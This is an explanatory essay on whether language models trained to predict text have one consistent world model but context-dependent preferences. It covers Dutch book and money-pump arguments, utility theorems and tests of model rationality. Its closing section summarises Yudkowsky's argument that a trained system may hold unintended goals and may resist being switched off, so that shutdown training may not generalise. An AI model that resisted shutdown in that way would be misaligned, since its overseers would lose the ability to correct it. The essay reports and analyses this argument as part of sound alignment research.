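# Coherent World Models and Incoherent Preferences in Systems Trained to Predict

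## Consistent beliefs, consistent goals and training by prediction

In philosophy and decision theory, a person's attitudes are coherent when they fit together. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely, and that a day without rain is also 60% likely, has incoherent beliefs, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Preferences can also be incoherent. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, then whichever of the three fruits they pick, they like another one better.

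The distinction between consistent beliefs and consistent goals has a new use in the study of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict text written by people who lived in the same world but wanted different things from it. A reasonable guess is that this training produces a single picture of the world but no single set of goals. Testing that guess requires separating the two kinds of consistency, which people seldom do when they call someone "rational" in everyday conversation.

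### Two kinds of coherence

People hold beliefs with different strengths. A person may be nearly certain of being alive, fairly confident of catching a train and doubtful of getting a seat on it. Philosophers call these strengths degrees of belief, or credences, and write them as numbers from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual rules. No credence is negative, and the credences across a set of possibilities sum to 1 if exactly one of the possibilities must be true. The person with the two 60% forecasts breaks the summing rule. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls rules of this kind coherence norms. Its simplest example is the rule against believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Coherent beliefs can still be false. A person who is 90% sure that the moon is made of cheese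 and 10% sure that it is not follows the summing rule but is badly wrong about the moon.

A preference ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) classes preferences as evaluations rather than opinions about matters of fact. The fruit-eater's preferences violate transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a person can compare any two options and the comparisons are transitive, a utility function can usually represent the ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes, such as 3 for apples, 2 for bananas and 1 for cherries. No utility function can represent the fruit-eater's circular preferences, because the number for apples would have to be larger than itself.

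Epistemic coherence is having beliefs that form one consistent model of the world, regardless of the context in which someone asks about them. Practical coherence is having preferences that form one stable ranking or utility function, also regardless of context.

The clause about context matters in both definitions because contexts often carry information, and responding to that information is not incoherent. Seeing dark clouds should raise a person's confidence that it will rain. Likewise, a person who wants an umbrella on wet days and none on dry ones has a single ranking, since an umbrella in the rain and an umbrella in the sun are different outcomes. Incoherence appears when the context changes an attitude without supplying anything relevant to it, as when someone becomes more confident of rain because the question was asked in French. Being consistent within each context is also not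 enough. A man who puts family above career at home, and career above family at the office, may have a transitive ranking in each place but no single ranking that covers both.

Either kind of coherence can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Her preferences are circular, even though she can see every ball and nothing is wrong with her beliefs about the boxes. Conversely, a commuter may always prefer arriving dry without an umbrella to arriving dry with one, and either to arriving wet, while holding the two inconsistent 60% forecasts. The inconsistency causes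 trouble only when the commuter decides whether to take the umbrella, because a choice under uncertainty depends on both credences and utilities. Philosophers commonly defend both kinds of coherence by pointing to the losses that incoherence can cause in such choices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person's own probabilities make acceptable but that together lose money in every case. A money pump is a series of trades that a person's preferences make acceptable but that lead to a similar loss.

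### Training by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". In training, the developer's software feeds the model the start of a real passage, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over a vast amount of text.

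The penalty that drives the adjustments is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards zero. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) writes the objective for a whole corpus as the sum, over every position in every document, of log p(actual next token | everything before it). Training increases this sum, which is the same as reducing total log loss.

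Suppose ten texts contain the words "The capital of Australia is". Eight continue with "Canberra", which is correct, and two with "Sydney", a common mistake. Nothing earlier in the texts distinguishes the eight from the two. Three possible predictions score as follows, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Loss when "Canberra" follows | Loss when "Sydney" follows | Average loss over the ten texts |
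|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The prediction that matches the writers' habits has the lowest loss. The one that is nearly certain of the truth has the highest, because the two mistaken texts add so much to its loss. If earlier words do show who is writing, the best probability for "Canberra" changes to nearly 0.99 in an atlas and much less in a collection of pupils' errors. Log loss thus rewards a model for picking up clues about who is writing and why, and it has no separate term for being right about Australia.

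This training is called pre-training, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. Base models are poor at conversation. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe two typical stages. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on pairs of requests and good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference tuning, each request comes with a preferred and a rejected response, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

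Post-training matters here because it brings human judgements of what is helpful or honest into the model. If an assistant shows steady preferences, they may come mostly from this stage rather than from prediction. Researchers can sometimes check this by comparing versions of a model to see when a given property appears. The developers of OLMo 2, one of the openly published models that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines, released the base model and a copy saved after each stage of post-training.

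A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that explains what people observe. For example, an infection can explain a fever and a rash. The latent variables behind a written sentence include facts about the world and the writer's aims. A model receives only the sentence during training, but Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that it may still come to encode these variables, because estimating what a writer believes and wants helps predict the next word.

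### Predicting, representing and wanting

Predicting what a writer will say, representing what is true, and wanting something are easy to confuse in a system trained to predict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model needs some representation of David's ambition, but it would be odd to conclude that the model wants the job. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats belief and desire as different attitudes that can attach to the same proposition. A system can believe that an earthquake has happened without having an earthquake as a goal. Even a thermostat, on Chalmers's account, plausibly has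 one state that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and another that represents the goal of 70.

A model can also predict accurately without stating what is true. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistakes, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting perfectly. We therefore cannot infer a model's picture of the world directly from its output. Accurate prediction also doesn't prove that the model has such a picture. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences. It never errs, but it has no model of the game in any helpful sense. Their definition of a world model requires an internal state from which some simple function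 can recover the state of the world, with further conditions to ensure that the network computed this information rather than receiving it ready-made in its input. Here, "world model" more loosely means the internal information a system uses to predict how facts fit together.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate world model. They reason that a belief is defective if it is false, but a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict the text badly. A false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. On their view, post-training that rewards truthfulness can turn such states into beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is too quick to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans still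 track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce.

Both sides could be right, since one is discussing the standard by which to judge a state and the other is discussing the role the state plays. The question about coherence applies either way, because the stored information can form one consistent picture or several that conflict, whether or not it counts as belief. Below, "belief" is shorthand for this information. Herrmann and Levinstein find it unclear whether language models have preferences, so "preference" will mean a pattern in what a model chooses or favours in its text, and does not imply that the model feels anything.

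### The thesis and what would test it

This report examines the thesis that a system trained only to predict text tends towards epistemic coherence but not practical coherence. Epistemic coherence here means that the system uses one world model to handle facts, whichever writer it is imitating. The preferences it displays instead form a conditional mixture of several distinct sets, whose weights depend on the context.

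Neither half of the thesis is obvious. Writers disagree about facts as well as goals, and Andreas concludes that where a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about anything. Beliefs would then belong only to the writers it simulates. A forum essay, *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, reaches a similar view for a different reason. It grants that language models contain many implicit models of the world, but calls them fragments and argues that the context switches between them without any clear boundary, so that fantasy can get mixed into physics. Using several models is not a fault in itself, since a biologist thinking about hormones rightly ignores quantum mechanics, but the essay argues that language models lack a consistent grasp of which model applies when. The half of the thesis about preferences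 also has a rival, the view that training leaves behind some common scale of better and worse on which every simulated character draws.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a model's beliefs are consistent by putting the same uncertain case to it in many forms. One prompt asks for a probability. Another tells the model to act if the probability exceeds 33%, a third tells it to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a fourth asks it to accept or refuse a bet at 2:1 odds. The last three are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility. If one number, inferred from some of the answers, predicts the rest, the model behaves as though it has a single degree of belief; if no such number exists, the answers are incoherent. The thesis also requires the number to stay the same when the model imitates a different writer. Sturgeon,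 Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give the example of a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, denies it. It would favour the thesis if the model's internal marking of the first statement as true persisted during the role-play, and count against it if the marking changed along with the words.

The corresponding test for preferences fits one utility function to choices made in some contexts and checks whether it predicts choices made in others. Failure supports the thesis only if the choices are orderly within each context, because random choices would also fail the test without showing a mixture of preferences. Success counts against the thesis, as would a finding that personas, the kinds of writer or character that a model can imitate, share one internal representation of how good an option is. *Probing Persona-Dependent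 Preferences in Language Models* (2026) investigates this possibility. In both cases, evidence from a base model is stronger than evidence from an assistant, because post-training may have made the assistant's preferences stable.

A fair comparison must also use factual questions and goals that writers disagree about to a similar degree. Almost all writers agree that Paris is in France, and almost all prefer health to illness, so a model that only copied the majority would look coherent on both. The thesis makes a distinctive prediction only where writers are divided, and about as divided over the fact as over the goal. In those cases, the model's internal judgment of the fact should stay the same whichever writer it imitates, while its choices about the goal should change with the writer.

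## What the betting and money-pump theorems show about each kind of consistency

Many results about rational belief and choice are called "coherence theorems", but they do not all concern the same attitudes. A Dutch book exposes a fault in credences, while a money pump exposes a fault in preferences, and neither result implies the other. A system trained to predict text faces something close to a Dutch book in training, but nothing like a money pump.

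### Betting losses and inaccuracy

Suppose the person with the two 60% forecasts will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and up to 60 cents for one worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person gets back $1.00 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 40%, the bookmaker would instead buy the two tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1.00. With credences of 60% and 40%, the two tickets cost $1.00 and return $1.00, so the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences is open to this kind of guaranteed loss, called a Dutch book, if and only if it breaks the rules of probability.

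The loss arises only if the person bets at prices that match their credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists as an assumption of the argument. Someone who dislikes gambling could hold the same two credences and refuse both tickets. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) adds that the prospect of losing money is a practical reason to change one's beliefs and has no obvious bearing on whether they represent the weather correctly. On Joyce's reading, the bets show that inconsistent beliefs lead to inconsistent preferences, since the person values the two tickets together at $1.20 but values the certain dollar they pay at $1.00.

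Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, tries to show that the fault lies in the beliefs. He imagines a twin who has the same credences, cares only about the money from the current deal, and always maximises expected gain. The twin buys both tickets and loses. He argues that nothing is wrong with the twin's desires or method of choosing, so the fault must be in the credences, which the original person shares. Schwarz is somewhat uneasy about one step, because a twin who cares only about the current deal does not care about the total loss. Even this version of the argument needs to add a desire for money and a rule for choosing to reveal the fault.

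Joyce's alternative, which needs neither, measures how far credences are from the truth. It counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the gap between each credence and that value, and adds the results. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The person can therefore know, without checking a forecast, that 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth than their own credences.

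We can see why this always works by plotting the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs of credences lie on the straight line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving to that point brings the pair closer to both ends of the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end is 0.52, the sum of the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, and the squared distance from there to the end, which is 0.50.

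*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends the result to any finite list of events and a wide class of penalties, called proper. Under a proper penalty, people expect to do best by announcing their actual credence. Someone 60% confident of rain expects a squared penalty of 0.24 from announcing 0.6, and 0.2425 from announcing 0.65. For every proper penalty, each incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative. The logarithmic penalty, which is proper, gives 1.43 for the pair of 0.6s and 1.39 for the pair of 0.5s. Log loss in training has the same form, but it scores predictions of the next token rather than of whether a statement is true.

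The argument depends on the choice of penalty. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, both pairs score exactly 1.00 and the argument fails. That penalty is not proper, but someone who doubts the probability rules may ask why only proper penalties should count. The philosopher Alexander Pruss develops a complaint that this requirement unfairly favors the probability rules, and concludes that accuracy arguments give those rules some support but not very much. The argument has, however, become stronger on a technical point. Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that need much weaker conditions.

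Someone 90% sure of rain and 10% sure of a dry day is coherent but scores 1.62 if it stays dry, about three times as bad as the person who gave each outcome 0.6. The theorem guarantees only that an incoherent forecaster could have made a forecast that scores better whatever happens. But it holds whether the forecaster loves rain, hates it or has no preferences at all, so it supports epistemic coherence without assuming any goals.

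### Paying to go round in a circle

The money pump works on the fruit-eater who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She starts with an apple. She pays a trader a cent to swap it for a cherry, because she likes cherries better. She then pays a cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and another to swap the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and three cents less. She knew what each fruit was and what each swap would cost, so false beliefs don't explain her loss.

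She might escape by thinking ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that accepting the second will lead her to accept the third, leaving her with an apple and less money. She prefers a cherry to that, so she stops after the first swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers with a different sequence of offers. The trader first offers to leave her alone with her apple for one cent. If she refuses, he will offer a banana for the apple, and if she refuses that too, he will offer a cherry for the apple. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the cherry at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between a banana and a cherry, and she would take the banana. So the first offer is a choice between a banana and an apple that costs a cent, and she prefers the apple. She pays for an apple that she could have kept for nothing by refusing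 every offer.

This argument assumes that she would pay some small amount for something she prefers. It also relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what she can still obtain, not on what she has already given up. This principle becomes important when she cannot compare some options.

Someone with a conditional mixture of preferences can lose money in much the same way, even if every set of preferences in it is orderly. The man who puts family first at home and career first at the office might pay $5 at home to get Friday evening off, and $5 at the office the next morning to give it up again. Anyone who deals with him in both places can collect $10 a week, but someone who meets him only at home can't.

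### From choices to utilities and probabilities

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which sets of preferences are equivalent to a utility function. Their theorem makes four assumptions about how a person ranks lotteries, which are options that give various outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
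- Transitivity: the condition that the fruit-eater breaks, here applied to liking one lottery at least as much as another.
- Independence: if they prefer apples to bananas, they also prefer a coin toss between an apple and a cherry to a coin toss between a banana and a cherry.
- Continuity: if they rank apples above bananas and bananas above cherries, a gamble that almost always gives an apple and otherwise a cherry beats a certain banana, and a gamble that almost always gives a cherry loses to it.

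The theorem is that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If someone who meets the conditions prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, we can give apples a utility of 1 and cherries 0. The utility of a banana is then the chance of an apple in the gamble between an apple and a cherry that they like exactly as much as a banana. If that chance is 70%, bananas have a utility of 0.7. Continuity ensures that such a gamble exists, and independence ensures that 0.7 is the right utility for bananas in every other lottery. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 10 for cherries, 80 for bananas and 110 for apples would represent the same preferences.

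A money pump is an argument for accepting one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It is separate from the theorem itself, which does not involve losses or exploitation. Gustafsson finds convincing money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The theorem also isn't about beliefs, because the description of each lottery includes its probabilities.

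The American statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for known probabilities in 1954. He began with acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, keeps you dry if it rains and leaves you carrying it for nothing if it doesn't. Savage used a person's preferences among acts to derive a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence. If someone would rather have $10 in the event of rain than $10 in the event of a dry day, they evidently think rain is more likely. We can put a number on this by comparing the rain bet with bets on a draw from 100 numbered balls, where the person has no preference among bets on single balls. If they are indifferent between $10 for rain and $10 for drawing any ball from 1 to 60, their probability of rain is 0.6. Savage then derived the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern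 did.

Savage's method separates what people believe from what they value in a unique way only if we assume that utility doesn't vary with the state of the world, so that $10 is worth the same to a person in the rain as in the sun. Suppose the method gives someone a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day, with a utility of 1 for $10 in both. A $10 bet on rain then has an expected utility of 0.6, and the same bet on a dry day has 0.4. Now suppose a second person thinks rain and a dry day equally likely, but finds every sum of money 1.2 times as valuable in the rain and 0.8 times as valuable in the dry, perhaps because taxis cost more on wet days. For this person, the expected utilities are also 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The two people agree about every bet that pays money, so we can't tell them apart by offering them such bets.

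Savage's theorem therefore doesn't show how to derive a utility function from a good world model. It starts from orderly preferences and, with an extra assumption, derives probabilities from them. No theorem derives orderly preferences from probabilities. A farmer who wants rain and a tourist who dreads it can both accept that the probability of rain is 0.6, along with an accurate account of what rain does to clothes, crops and traffic. So can someone with circular preferences among three ways of spending a wet afternoon. This information determines what would probably follow from each act, but not how to rank the results, or whether a single ranking exists at all.

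### Do incomplete preferences lose out?

Many writers on advanced AI have claimed that certain theorems show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will tend to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage make no claim about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses but constrain only credences. The closest candidate, the complete class theorem, shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

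Completeness is the doubtful condition. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither without being indifferent. An indifferent person would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it, but many people would still be unable to choose. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A person with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent their preferences.

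A critic commenting on Thornley's argument replied that these gaps make the agent exploitable. Whenever the agent can't compare two goods, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no preference that gave it a reason to object. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The owner can't rank the two options in either swap, but ends up plainly worse off than if they had kept the egg. If the threat of such losses forces preferences to be complete, the rest of the argument can use the complete class theorem.

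Thornley answered that the owner need only refuse any option they rank below one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, they refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they never preferred the reduced egg to the album. The critic objected that a rock can't be exploited either, since it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, whereas his imagined agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar and can be as powerful as we like.

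Thornley acknowledged that the policy has drawbacks. The agent must have transitive strict preferences, know in advance which trades are coming and be able to reason backwards from them. The policy also violates Gustafsson's separability principle. If two people can choose between the album and the reduced egg, and one has just given up the full egg while the other never owned it, the policy restricts only the first. Gustafsson thinks this history should make no difference. Thornley's claim about the theorems holds whichever of them is right, because Gustafsson had to add an argument about trading, with its own assumptions, to get completeness. Whether incomplete preferences are a practical weakness depends on whether the agent can remember what it has turned down and choose accordingly. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of what it turned down in earlier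 ones unless someone supplies it.

Another post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tests the disputed claim with a game. The player can leave with nothing, or stay and name any whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the player loses; otherwise the player wins. Leaving is not dominated, since naming any particular number might lose. But no expected-utility maximiser would leave, because with infinitely many numbers, some must have a low enough probability of matching to be worth naming, however bad it is to lose. The game shows that avoiding domination is a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. It needs infinitely many numbers, though, and the post leaves open whether the same can happen in games with a fixed maximum length.

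### Whether the arguments run the two kinds together

These results suggest that people use the word "coherent" too loosely when they conclude that any sufficiently capable mind will be coherent and so will have a utility function. Incoherent credences and circular preferences both lead to sure losses, but the result about credences doesn't support any conclusion about goals. An agent whose credences follow every rule of probability can break all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences.

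The natural defence of these arguments is that they were about agents who act. Such agents choose using both credences and utilities, so a fault in either can harm them. On one old view, credences and utilities cannot be separated even in principle. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Joyce quotes, described a degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". An agent who acts needs both sorts of coherence, so it makes sense to argue for them together.

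The defence works for a trader or a robot with a job to do, but it assumes that the system has something at stake in its choices, and it doesn't let us infer one kind of coherence from the other. The accuracy argument applies even when nothing is at stake, because credences can still be closer to or further from the facts, so incoherent credences still have a defect. Circular preferences have no obvious defect of this kind, unless there are facts about what is worth wanting that they could fail to match. Even if an ideal predictor has a utility function over its own outputs, as some people hold, that function would rank predictions rather than the events they describe.

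### Coherent probabilities for text, incoherent answers about the world

A language model's probabilities for which text will come next are coherent by construction. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, and the probabilities of all passages of a given length also sum to 1. If the model bets on upcoming text at these probabilities, no one can make a Dutch book against it.

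However, the events the model predicts are strings of text. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 after the question "Will it rain tomorrow?", and the same probabilities after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" Each pair sums to 1. The rules of probability don't connect the two pairs, because they follow different strings, and both may be excellent predictions if people tend to answer "yes" to either kind of question. But if we treat them as credences about the weather, they are the same 0.6 and 0.6 that cost the bettor 20 cents. The accuracy theorem applies in full to the model's forecasts of text, but it applies to credences about the weather only if the model's answers to different questions come from one underlying estimate.

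In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein calls this further condition semantic coherence. He argues that a model that meets it will still be exploitable, because its outputs depend on the most probable answer rather than an average. Suppose A and B are claims that can't both be true, such as that two different teams will win the same league. The model divides its probability among three coherent hypotheses about how likely A and B are.

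| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The model answers 30% when asked about A alone, because no other answer has as much weight. It answers 40% for B for the same reason. But it answers 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. If the model bets at these rates on tickets worth $100, it buys A for $30 and B for $40, sells "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens.

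Goldstein builds the money pump in the same way. The model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 to each of B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The total weights favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by 0.6 to 0.4, so a model that picks the more probable answer will choose in a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which each voter has a consistent ranking but the majority does not. Similarly, when a system is trained on text by many writers, the most common answers can form a cycle even if each writer's preferences are consistent.

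Goldstein's examples of exploitability depend on the particular weights, although he presents exploitability as a consequence of the architecture. If one hypothesis or ranking has more than half the weight, it decides every comparison and the answers are coherent, as his own conditions allow. He expects prediction to keep models more uncertain than that. Spreading probability over many rankings does not guarantee a cycle, although he suggests it does once there are enough of them. If the ranking A, B, C has a weight of 0.2 and each of the other five possible rankings has 0.16, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 0.52 to 0.48, so there is no cycle.

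Many systems sample their words from the token probabilities, and Goldstein thinks this makes matters worse. With the weights in his own example, three separate answers would form a cycle 28% of the time. But his claim that any two rankings are enough to produce a cycle is too strong. If the model switches only between the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B, it always chooses A over the other two, so its choices can never form a cycle. A trader could still profit by charging it a fee each time its ranking of B and C switched. The model would be likely to lose money this way over many trades, whereas a money pump guarantees a loss.

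The exploitation also requires separate conversations. Goldstein accepts that a model which can see its earlier answers of 30% and 40% could then answer 70%, and that a powerful model might therefore be coherent for the length of a conversation. On this view, any agent exists only within one context, which resembles a conditional mixture. The argument allows the agent in one conversation to have different goals from the agent in the next.

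The last row of the table matters most for the difference between beliefs and goals. Averaging the model's probabilities directly gives 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent because the first two sum to the third. An average of coherent probability functions is always coherent, so the Dutch book exploits the way the system turns its probabilities into an answer. Goldstein replies that such internal probabilities are not beliefs, because they do not combine with desires to produce coherent action. That may be right about belief in the full sense, but a system can store consistent information without having desires.

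Averaging doesn't fix the preferences in the same way, because a ranking doesn't show how much better its first choice is than its second, and even a utility function has an arbitrary unit. Suppose we give 3 points to the top option in each of Goldstein's rankings, 1 to the middle and 0 to the last. B comes last, with an average of 1.2 points against 1.4 for A and for C. If the middle option gets 2 points instead, B comes first, with 1.8 against 1.6 for each of the others. To merge several sets of preferences into one, someone has to decide how their strengths compare.

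### Testing beliefs, preferences and their combination

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) turns this separation into three tests that need only a model's own responses. Each test is based on an "if and only if" theorem, so if a set of responses passes, no further test of the same responses can show that they violate the standard of rationality being tested.

The test for beliefs uses de Finetti's theorem. The tester asks for the probabilities of several logically related events, and a computer finds the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. That profit is the score, so coherent answers score zero. The two forecasts of 0.6 score 0.1, because the bookmaker makes 20 cents on two one-dollar bets.

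The test for preferences uses a theorem about shopping by the economist Sydney Afriat. The tester gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, and repeats this with other prices. Suppose that apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and the model spends its $8 on four apples. When the tester swaps the prices, it spends $8 on four bananas. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $4, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. No utility function that increases with quantity can explain this. Andrews measures the inconsistency by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink by half, so the model scores 0.5, while a consistent shopper would score 1.

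A model could pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences. The third test, based on work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks for this using purchases of tickets that pay out in different states of the world. Suppose some tickets pay $1 if it rains and others pay $1 if it doesn't. With $4.24 to spend, the model buys six rain tickets at 44 cents and four dry tickets at 40 cents. With $42.40 to spend and the prices reversed, it buys 40 rain tickets and 60 dry ones. The model could not have afforded the second basket on the first occasion, so the two choices are consistent as purchases and pass Afriat's test. But if extra money never becomes more valuable as one gets richer, buying more of the more expensive ticket makes sense only if one thinks that outcome is more likely. Under that assumption, the first purchase implies that rain is more likely and the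 second that dry weather is, so no single probability of rain and single utility function for money can explain both.

The third test has the same weakness as Savage's derivation, since it assumes that a dollar is worth as much in the rain as in dry weather. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also give a version without this assumption. He found no published use of the combined test on a language model. On tests of preferences alone, he reports that GPT-3.5, a post-trained assistant, scored above 0.997 on average in each of four kinds of budget task, but that the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets.

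Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles ought to agree. This is sensible for judging a single decision-maker, but the thesis about prediction depends on comparing roles, so a researcher would also have to test the answers from all roles together. A conditional mixture of preferences should fail these combined tests. Stated probabilities might fail too, because the model should give different chances of a storm when playing a forecaster than when playing a superstitious sailor. A researcher would need evidence from inside the model to find out whether both answers draw on the same picture of the weather.

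## Two arguments from 2022 for unified beliefs and divided goals

In training, the only pressure on a language model comes from log loss, not from bookmakers or money pumps. Two essays from 2022 give reasons to think this pressure affects beliefs and goals differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay discusses what training can correct, and the other, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, discusses whose goals a predictor displays. Neither essay reports an experiment, and they support different parts of the thesis.

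### What training can correct

Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, wrote "AGI Ruin" as a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 21 starts from the idea that factual questions have something close to a single right answer. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, training penalises them, and the correction tends to fit with everything else the system has learned. For example, a model that wrongly places Canberra on the coast will predict too many harbours, ferries and sea views in texts about the city, and correcting that one belief improves all of these predictions.

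Yudkowsky argues that nothing comparable happens with goals. The possible utility functions are endless, and they include "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", sets of goals that an agent would keep after thinking them over. A person who wants above all to collect stamps could learn everything about the world and still want stamps. Two sets of goals can also lead to the same behaviour in every situation that arises in training and different behaviour elsewhere, in which case training can't select one over the other. His example is human evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It produced brains that could get people to the Moon, but people also invented contraception, which lets them have fewer descendants.

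Yudkowsky still expects trained systems to have consistent goals, but ones that nobody intended. The stamp collector is perfectly coherent, and so is the paperclip maximiser that he uses as an example of a dangerous AI. He thinks that coherence in a capable mind would defeat attempts to build in exceptions. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In the MIRI essay he compares training such an agent to accept shutdown with training a system that is good at arithmetic to answer 555 to 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception for the problems it was trained on and lose it on new ones. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and Doom 2*, traces Yudkowsky's expectation of utility maximisers to a belief that superintelligent systems will by default care purely about future outcomes, though a commenter doubted that Yudkowsky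 ever said anything so strong.

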